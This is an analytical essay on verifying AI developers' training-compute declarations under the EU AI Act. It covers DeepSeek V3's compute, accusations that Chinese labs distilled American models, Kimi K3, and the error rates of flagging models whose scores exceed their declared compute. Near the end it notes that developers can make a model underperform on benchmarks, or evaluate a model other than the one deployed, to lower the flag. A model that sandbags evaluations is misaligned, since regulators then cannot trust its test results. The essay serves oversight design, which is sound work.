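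DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It probably also excludes training an in-house teacher model. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and 5,000 hours would hardly be enough to train one, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning alone took 100,000. The EU's rules would let DeepSeek leave both out of a compute declaration. Most of the argument over whether V3 "really" cost $6 million is therefore about the company's budget and has little bearing on the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP from V3's size and token count.

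### Do the hours fit the compute?

Dividing that compute by the chip-hours gives the average speed of each chip. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also gives the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a useful comparison.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Operations per second, per chip | 3.3 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
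| Share of 16-bit peak speed (about 10^15) | 33% | 34% |

Both results are within the usual range of 20 to 60%, so DeepSeek's declaration is physically plausible. DeepSeek's chips also did about as much work per hour as Meta's. V3 was cheap to train because it needed fewer operations, probably mainly due to its mixture-of-experts design.

The check leaves some room for hidden compute. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 60% of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the declared hours, above the EU threshold. That is an extreme upper limit, and DeepSeek would have needed about 54 trillion tokens to use that much compute on V3, compared with the 14.8 trillion it reported. DeepSeek is the only source for both the token count and the hours.

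### The argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued in January 2025 that V3 needed no special explanation. He took DeepSeek's cost at face value, with the same caveat about the token count. His argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year, so by the time of V3 a model as good as GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less than they did.
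2. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount worth roughly another factor of 2 in cost.
3. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than they did.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so V3 was on trend at best.

This is a compute factor corrected for drift, but measured in dollars. Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much as V3 if it cost $30 million, and 8 times as much if it cost $45 million.

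Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. His factor of 2, like the fourfold rate, is his own judgement. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would eliminate that factor. Even without it, if Sonnet cost $50 million and the trend explains only a factor of 3, the unexplained remainder of about 3 is below the limit of 5 used for Heron. The MIT regression also gave DeepSeek a modest compute factor of 2.3, though it appears to have overstated V3's compute.

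### Reports of more chips

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei repeats the report but says he can't be certain that it is true. He also corrects his earlier statements that all 50,000 were H100s. H100s were never legal to export to China, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the export controls.

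DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of the reported 50,000. At the same speed, all 50,000 could have supplied about 8 × 10^25 FLOP over the same two months. The true figure would be lower because the total includes H20s, which are less efficient for training. A stock that large would have let DeepSeek train a much bigger model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did so, because AI companies use most of their chips for experiments and other work.

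A small chip stock wouldn't rule out hidden compute either, because a developer can rent chips abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with hard drives of training data in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek reported using for V3.

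### What account logs can show

The distillation accusations rest on more direct evidence. Taipei Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, warning that DeepSeek was using distillation to train its next model. In passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically.

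Anthropic published a more detailed accusation later that month. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In one set of prompts, users asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces for training a student model.

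Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so a capability residual can't have prompted the case. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US policy organisation SCSP, lists the number of exchanges for all four companies and warns that nobody has independently verified these numbers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies that range to all four companies.

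| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

The Alibaba figure covers about six weeks of spring 2026. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic for a much larger number, 151 million messages in three months. The longer period doesn't explain the difference unless the traffic rose sharply or Anthropic found more accounts.

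Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He compares the larger totals with the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3, and thinks data on that scale could meaningfully improve a model. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens, close to the top of DeepSeek's range, are enough to distil R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek used some of its exchanges to grade answers and rewrite politically sensitive ones, so it probably got fewer reasoning traces than the total suggests.

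Even the largest total would barely change a compute declaration. If Claude uses 200 billion parameters per token (Anthropic has not published the number), processing 720 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. For a model of V3's size, the error from leaving that out would be well within the Commission's 30% tolerance.

Account logs are good evidence that somebody collected a model's outputs, but they don't show which model the developer trained on them or how much its scores rose as a result. Anthropic's logs therefore don't establish its claim that these developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

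### A government advisory and 300 documents

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) makes a broader accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

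The agencies list a dozen American models as teachers for V3 and R1, along with skills such as legal work and writing, but they give no token counts or test results for DeepSeek. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates to V3 and R1. If so, most of the list can't help explain why the original models scored so well.

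Reuters looked for evidence in published records instead, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times carried the results in November 2026 under the headline *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

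Anyone can check these papers, unlike private logs. They show that Chinese researchers trained models on American outputs and often said so. But training a finished model on 10,750 examples is a small experiment, and the papers that Reuters describes don't show how much of any company's flagship model's capability came from a teacher model.

### Replies, and distillation in the other direction

China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro. The foreign ministry called the allegations false. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no firm commitments.

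DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo, and Alibaba didn't respond to questions about the document review. SCSP mentions that Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about supplying chips.

The commerce ministry's claim has some support. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs for training competitors.

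Open teachers also make account logs less useful, because a developer can run an open model on its own chips, leaving no outside company with a record of the requests. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that strong open models make it harder to tell who the teacher was, because developers no longer need access to Claude or GPT.

### How much distillation explains

The strongest claims about distillation's effect are based on model performance. 80,000 Hours reports that the US has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and that researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind on compute alone, but the actual lag is about six and a half months. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

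The estimate is a residual for China as a whole. The observed lag is half the expected one, and half of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale is fourfold, so the estimate seems to attribute the entire remainder to distillation. Better methods, a wrong estimate of China's compute or heavier preparation for benchmarks could account for some of it. Lambert thinks Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look a little closer to the American frontier than they are. SCSP, which supports stronger action against distillation, concedes that benchmark data alone can't separate home-grown progress from gains through distillation.

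Such estimates can be weak even for a single model, such as R1. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. If the two models were equally capable, R1 would have a compute factor of 10 relative to o1. But if the guess for o1 is no more accurate than the "Speculative" entries in Epoch AI's database, the factor could be anywhere from 0.3 to 300.

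In its essay, Epoch AI takes the more moderate view that distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. Distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond but hundreds of times or more on MATH, which suggests that the benefit is narrow. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed similar open models with a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats that as an upper limit on the benefit of distillation.

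Other researchers put the effect lower still. Lambert mainly argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which a teacher's answers can't replace. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs are a very good starting point for reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, felt most by the independent companies. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work gave Reuters a similar view, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes of that progress.

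None of these opinions is based on a direct measurement, which would require training the same model with and without the teacher's text and comparing the scores, as researchers did with small student models. Only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived both suspicions. According to *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews, a White House official said the US had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, and had trained K3 in Thailand on Nvidia's GB300 chips in breach of export rules. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations instead.

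K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release, close behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. But it did much worse on independent tests of hacking and mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation. They could be explained equally well if Moonshot had focused its own training on other skills.

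Moonshot hasn't declared how much compute it used to train K3, so nobody can calculate a compute factor from a declared figure. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, notes that the company hasn't published the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours. Moonshot has published the architecture, which has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token. Every trillion tokens of pre-training therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and K3 would cross the EU threshold at 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

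The alleged GB300s aren't needed to explain a run of that size. The same article guesses that Moonshot has thousands of Hopper-class chips and probably no large cluster of the newer generation. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, 5,000 Hopper-class chips could supply 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. K3 may have used far more compute than that, or different chips, but we can't tell from its size and score alone.

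The accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek include no proof of hidden compute. Moonshot has not declared a compute total that could be compared with its records, and neither the reports of 50,000 chips nor the account logs contradict DeepSeek's figure for V3. These disputes therefore give inspectors no confirmed example for testing whether a high compute factor can reveal a false declaration.

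## Setting the threshold and reading a flag

Without a confirmed false declaration to test against, an inspector can't measure how often a high compute factor exposes one. The inspector can only estimate this rate from how widely compute factors vary among developers who report accurately and from a guess about how much compute the others hide.

### Error rates for a given limit

The calculation below assumes that compute factors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles gives a standard deviation of about 0.63 tenfold steps, or a factor of 4.3. If L is the limit for a flag and H is the true compute divided by the declared compute, then

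share of honest models flagged = P(Z > log₁₀(L) ÷ 0.63)

share of false declarations caught = P(Z > (log₁₀(L) − log₁₀(H)) ÷ 0.63)

where Z is a standard normal variable. With a limit of 10, the first formula gives P(Z > 1.59), or about 6%. A developer who used ten times the declared compute will typically have a model with a compute factor of exactly 10, so the limit catches half of such cases. It catches only 20% of developers who used three times what they declared.

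The next table applies several limits to 1,000 models, 20 of which (2%) had ten times their declared compute. The 2% is a guess.

| Limit | Honest models flagged, of 980 | Tenfold cases caught, of 20 | Share of flags that are right | Chance of catching a threefold case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 131 | 14 | 9% | 36% |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 15% | 20% |
| 20 | 19 | 6 | 25% | 10% |
| 30 | 9 | 4 | 33% | 6% |

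A limit of 10 flags only 6% of honest developers, but about 85% of its flags fall on them because they far outnumber dishonest ones. If 10% of developers hid tenfold compute, half the flags would be right.

The last column matters most for the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP can declare half the threshold by understating its compute by only a factor of 3, and no limit in the table catches most developers that do this.

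An old baseline causes more false flags. If the baseline is one year old and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10 flags about 36% of honestly reported models. It catches 89% of the tenfold cases, but only about 5% of flags are correct.

The error rates are probably higher for the largest models too, because their scores rise more slowly with compute, so the same scatter in scores means a wider scatter in estimated compute. If large models' scores scatter as much in log-odds as those of other models, a limit of 10 flags about 17% of honestly reported large models.

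### If the bell curve is wrong

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption. Ho and colleagues ran four normality tests on the residuals in their benchmark data, and all but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found a significant departure from normality. The compute factors in the MIT study are a different quantity and may be closer to normal or further from it.

The assumption matters little at a limit of 10 but much more at higher limits. Suppose compute factors have the same 41-fold gap but more extreme values, as in a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. A limit of 10 then flags 7% of models from honest developers instead of 6%, but a limit of 30 flags 3% instead of 1%. If 2% of developers hide tenfold compute, about 13% of flags are correct at either limit, so raising the limit would reduce the number of flags without making them more reliable.

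### Average, boundary or the developer's own models

The 6% false-alarm rate applies to an inspector who already knows how efficient a developer usually is, because the 41-fold gap is what remains after Mertens and colleagues removed lasting differences between companies. An inspector who compares every model with one industry average has to add those differences back. The published effects for the ten major developers have a standard deviation of about 0.44 orders of magnitude. Combining this with the earlier standard deviation of 0.63 gives a total of 0.77.

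| What the limit is based on | Honest models flagged | Tenfold cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute of an average model from any major developer | 10% | 50% |
| The capability boundary, which 2% of models exceed | 2% | 23% |
| Ten times the compute of the same developer's average model | 6% | 50%, if earlier declarations were accurate |

Comparing every developer with the industry average puts efficient developers at a disadvantage. Using the published estimates of developer effects, a limit of 10 would flag about a third of Microsoft's models even if every declaration were accurate. It would catch only 13% of models from a developer that had DeepSeek's lower measured efficiency and hid nine tenths of its compute. These effects are uncertain, but any limit based on an industry average will have this bias.

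If compute factors follow a bell curve, the capability boundary is equivalent to a stricter limit of about 38 on the average. But Zhang and colleagues can check the boundary by counting how many models exceed it in each compute range and each period, whereas an error in the assumed bell curve could go unnoticed.

That count also helps the inspector interpret a flag. Zhang and colleagues expect a new training recipe or architecture to push many models above the old boundary at once. If models from six companies exceed it in one quarter, the inspector should refit the boundary before writing to any of the companies. A single model above the boundary is more suspicious when all the others remain below it.

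Comparing a model with the developer's own earlier models misses a company that always underreports compute by the same factor. It also requires several earlier models. With only two, the error in their average raises the false-alarm rate from 6% to about 10%, which is no better than comparing with the industry average.

The choice of test also matters. On MATH Level 5, with its 186-fold gap, a limit of 10 flags 13% of honest models, and the inspector would have to raise it to about 26 to get back to 6%. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and the instruction-following test IFEval. Further training therefore has less room to raise an MMLU-Pro score, so a large residual there is harder to explain by skilful fine-tuning.

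### False alarms in a simulated search

Ho and colleagues measured false alarms in a related problem when they tested whether benchmark scores could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They generated artificial scores, so they knew whether an acceleration had occurred. Their program fits a bent line to the capability trend, placing the bend at the date that gives the best fit. It reports an acceleration if the slope after that date is sufficiently steeper than the slope before it.

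With moderate noise, the program detected a real doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But when progress was steady, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further and combining it with other evidence.

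The 38% doesn't apply to compute declarations, because the program looks for a bend in a trend and an inspector looks at one model. But one likely cause of the program's false alarms does apply. The program picks the best-fitting date out of many, and searching enough dates usually turns up an apparent bend even in noise. An inspector who runs six tests and reports the largest compute factor has the same problem. If the tests were independent and each had a 6% false-alarm rate, 29% of honest models would exceed the limit on at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true rate is between 6% and 29%. The inspector can avoid the problem by choosing the test and the limit before seeing the scores.

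Results just short of a threshold also need care. On real data, the program detected that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from about April 2024, some months before reasoning models appeared. This didn't count as an acceleration because Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at 2.

### Adding a knowledge profile and a distillation test

Further evidence can raise or lower the probability that a flag is right. The standard way to calculate this uses odds:

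odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer hid compute, divided by its probability if the developer did not. With a limit of 10, a tenfold case is flagged 50% of the time and an honest model 5.6% of the time, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8.9. A base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 before the flag. Multiplying by 8.9 gives odds of 8.9 to 49, which is the 15% in the table.

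Heron's compute factor is exactly 10, the least suspicious value that reaches the limit. The 15% is an average that includes models with factors of 30 or 100. For a factor of exactly 10, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, which is the height of one bell curve divided by the height of the other at that point. Heron's probability of hidden compute is therefore only about 7%.

That figure combines all honest explanations. A fuller calculation separates out distillation, which requires error rates for the additional tests. For distillation, only preliminary error rates exist. *Poster* (2026), a small laboratory study, used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the base of every student. Applied to one example at a time, the test caught 8.6% of distilled cases at a 5% false-alarm rate, barely better than chance. Pooling the same signal over 500 examples separated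 distilled from independent models perfectly.

The perfect result is weaker evidence than it sounds because, with the 50 comparison models of each kind that the researchers trained, the method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 2%. A positive result could support a likelihood ratio of up to 50. In a real case, the inspector might also not know the teacher or the base model.

Nobody has published error rates for using a knowledge profile in this way, so the following case depends on assumptions:

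- Before any testing, 2% of developers hid tenfold compute, 20% used distillation worth a factor of 10, and 78% did neither.
- Half the models with hidden compute know far more obscure facts than their declared size predicts. So do 10% of the others, some of them because they are sparse.
- The distillation test is positive for 80% of distilled models and 5% of the rest.

Suppose Heron has as much knowledge as a much larger model and its distillation test is negative. The table shows how each result changes the probabilities, which are rounded.

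| Evidence so far | Hidden compute | Distillation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| Compute factor of 10 | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| And knowledge typical of a much larger model | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| And a negative distillation test | 28% | 12% | 61% |

Three results that all point towards hidden compute raise its probability from 2% to 28%. This would justify a serious investigation, but an honest explanation is still more likely. If the model instead has ordinary knowledge and tests positive for distillation, the probability of hidden compute falls to 0.3% and the probability of distillation rises to 93%.

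The 0.3% estimate depends on the assumption that no developer both distils and hides compute. If every developer who hid compute also distilled, and hidden compute and distillation together accounted for the factor of 10, the same results would leave a 5% probability of hidden compute. A positive distillation test helps clear a developer only to the extent that developers who hide compute distil less often than those who don't.

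### When two signals have the same cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if, under each explanation, one result doesn't make another more likely. Suppose Heron exceeds a limit of 10 on three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios of 8.9 gives about 700 and puts the probability of hidden compute at 94%. But if Heron's developer has good training methods, those methods will have raised all three scores, so the second and third flags add little evidence to the first.

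Benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues found that three weighted averages of scores accounted for about 95% of the variation in their data, and only one of the three rose clearly with training compute. Ho and colleagues cite a similar analysis in which two such averages explained most of the variation. An inspector can therefore average the three compute factors on a logarithmic scale and treat the result as one piece of evidence. If the factors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the spread by only 7%, and the probability that a flag is right rises from 15% to about 19%, far short of 94%.

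The worked case may contain the same mistake. A developer with an unusually large and clean text collection could honestly produce a model with both a high residual and a lot of factual knowledge. If 25%, rather than the assumed 10%, of honest models with a compute factor of 10 had this knowledge profile, the final probability of hidden compute would be 13% instead of 28%.

Documents can share a cause too, as when two compute estimates agree because one company wrote the records behind both.

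Physical measurements are much less likely to share a cause with test results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks whether a chip is doing the declared kind of work by measuring the current that feeds it. With its full set of reference measurements, the method flagged every sample of ordinary training that didn't match the declared work. Good data or a strong teacher model can't produce that signal. However, someone has to record the current while the chips are running, so the method can't settle questions about a model that is already trained.

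### Developers who respond to the check

All these error rates assume that developers don't change their behaviour because of the check. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model underperform on benchmarks, and that the model evaluated may differ from the one in use. Either would lower the compute factor. A zero residual is therefore weak evidence that a declaration is accurate, and a regulator shouldn't let developers avoid other checks by scoring low.

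A developer with a high compute factor might instead attribute it to distillation, since outsiders can rarely disprove that. But the claim commits the developer to details that an inspector can ask about, such as which teacher model it used, when, and how much text the teacher generated.

An honest developer may still have trouble supplying the numbers. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with unknown compute. Gaps in such records are not evidence of concealment, but a developer who claims that distillation explains a tenfold factor should at least be able to show that the model-generated text exists.

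### What a flag should lead to

When most flags are wrong, a flag can justify steps that place little burden on an honest developer, but not a fine or a public accusation. The inspector first checks the comparison itself, including the age of the baseline, the token budgets and whether the model is sparse. This check may remove the flag before anyone contacts the developer.

The next step is a repeat evaluation, which has to rule out one of the rival explanations. Repeating the same kind of test would achieve little, because the limited number of questions causes only a small part of the scatter. New questions can rule out contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct sign of contamination. A model that trained on the questions may reproduce them word for word, even though the tester didn't supply them. The base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's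 problems together with their reference solutions.

Exact reproduction is much stronger evidence than a statistical contamination test. When Zarzecki and colleagues applied two such tests to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, most model families tested positive on at least some benchmarks. If a test is positive for nearly every model, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a positive result can't explain why one model stands out.

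The repeat can also give all models equal practice before testing them. If that halved the spread of compute factors, a limit of 5 would flag about 1% of honest models and catch 83% of the tenfold cases. With 2% of developers hiding tenfold compute, more than half the flags would be correct. No limit in the first table does nearly as well, so reducing the spread helps more than changing the limit.

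If the flag survives, the inspector can ask for training records. According to Erben and colleagues, Article 91 of the AI Act gives the regulator power to request documents and information. They also list what a developer should have shortly before a large training run begins:

- the number and type of chips assigned to each stage
- the expected fraction of peak speed and the number format
- results of small-scale experiments, the model design and the size of the dataset
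- the shortest and longest planned training times, with milestones

These records are especially useful because the developer wrote them before anyone had a reason to question the result. If experiments with small models had predicted Heron's score at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that would be good evidence of an efficient method. The inspector could then repeat one of the small runs.

Records of the declared training run can't rule out a second, undeclared one. The developer has to account for all its chips to rule that out. Suppose Heron's developer shows that it controlled only 2,000 chips in the six months before release. At the speed of DeepSeek's chips, those 2,000 could have performed about 10^25 FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10^25 that a tenfold case would require. If the developer had no other chips and did no earlier training, this rules out a tenfold case, but not a threefold one, which would need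 only 9 × 10^24.

Outside confirmation makes such an account more convincing. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data as proof of compliance, which would avoid some of the legal problems of demanding it from companies outside Europe. They also recommend protected channels for employees who want to report violations, and Article 87 of the Act already applies the EU's whistleblower rules to such reports. Because an employee's report doesn't depend on benchmark scores, it could change the estimated odds of a violation far more than another test would.

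A finding of non-compliance should require that this material contradict the declaration, for example through chip records that imply more than ten times the declared compute, the gap that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence. If the records, the chip account and the small-scale runs all agree with the declaration, the inspector should close the case and add Heron to the reference models, even if its high score remains unexplained. Excluding cleared models would make the baseline too low, and the next efficient developer would look more suspicious than it should.
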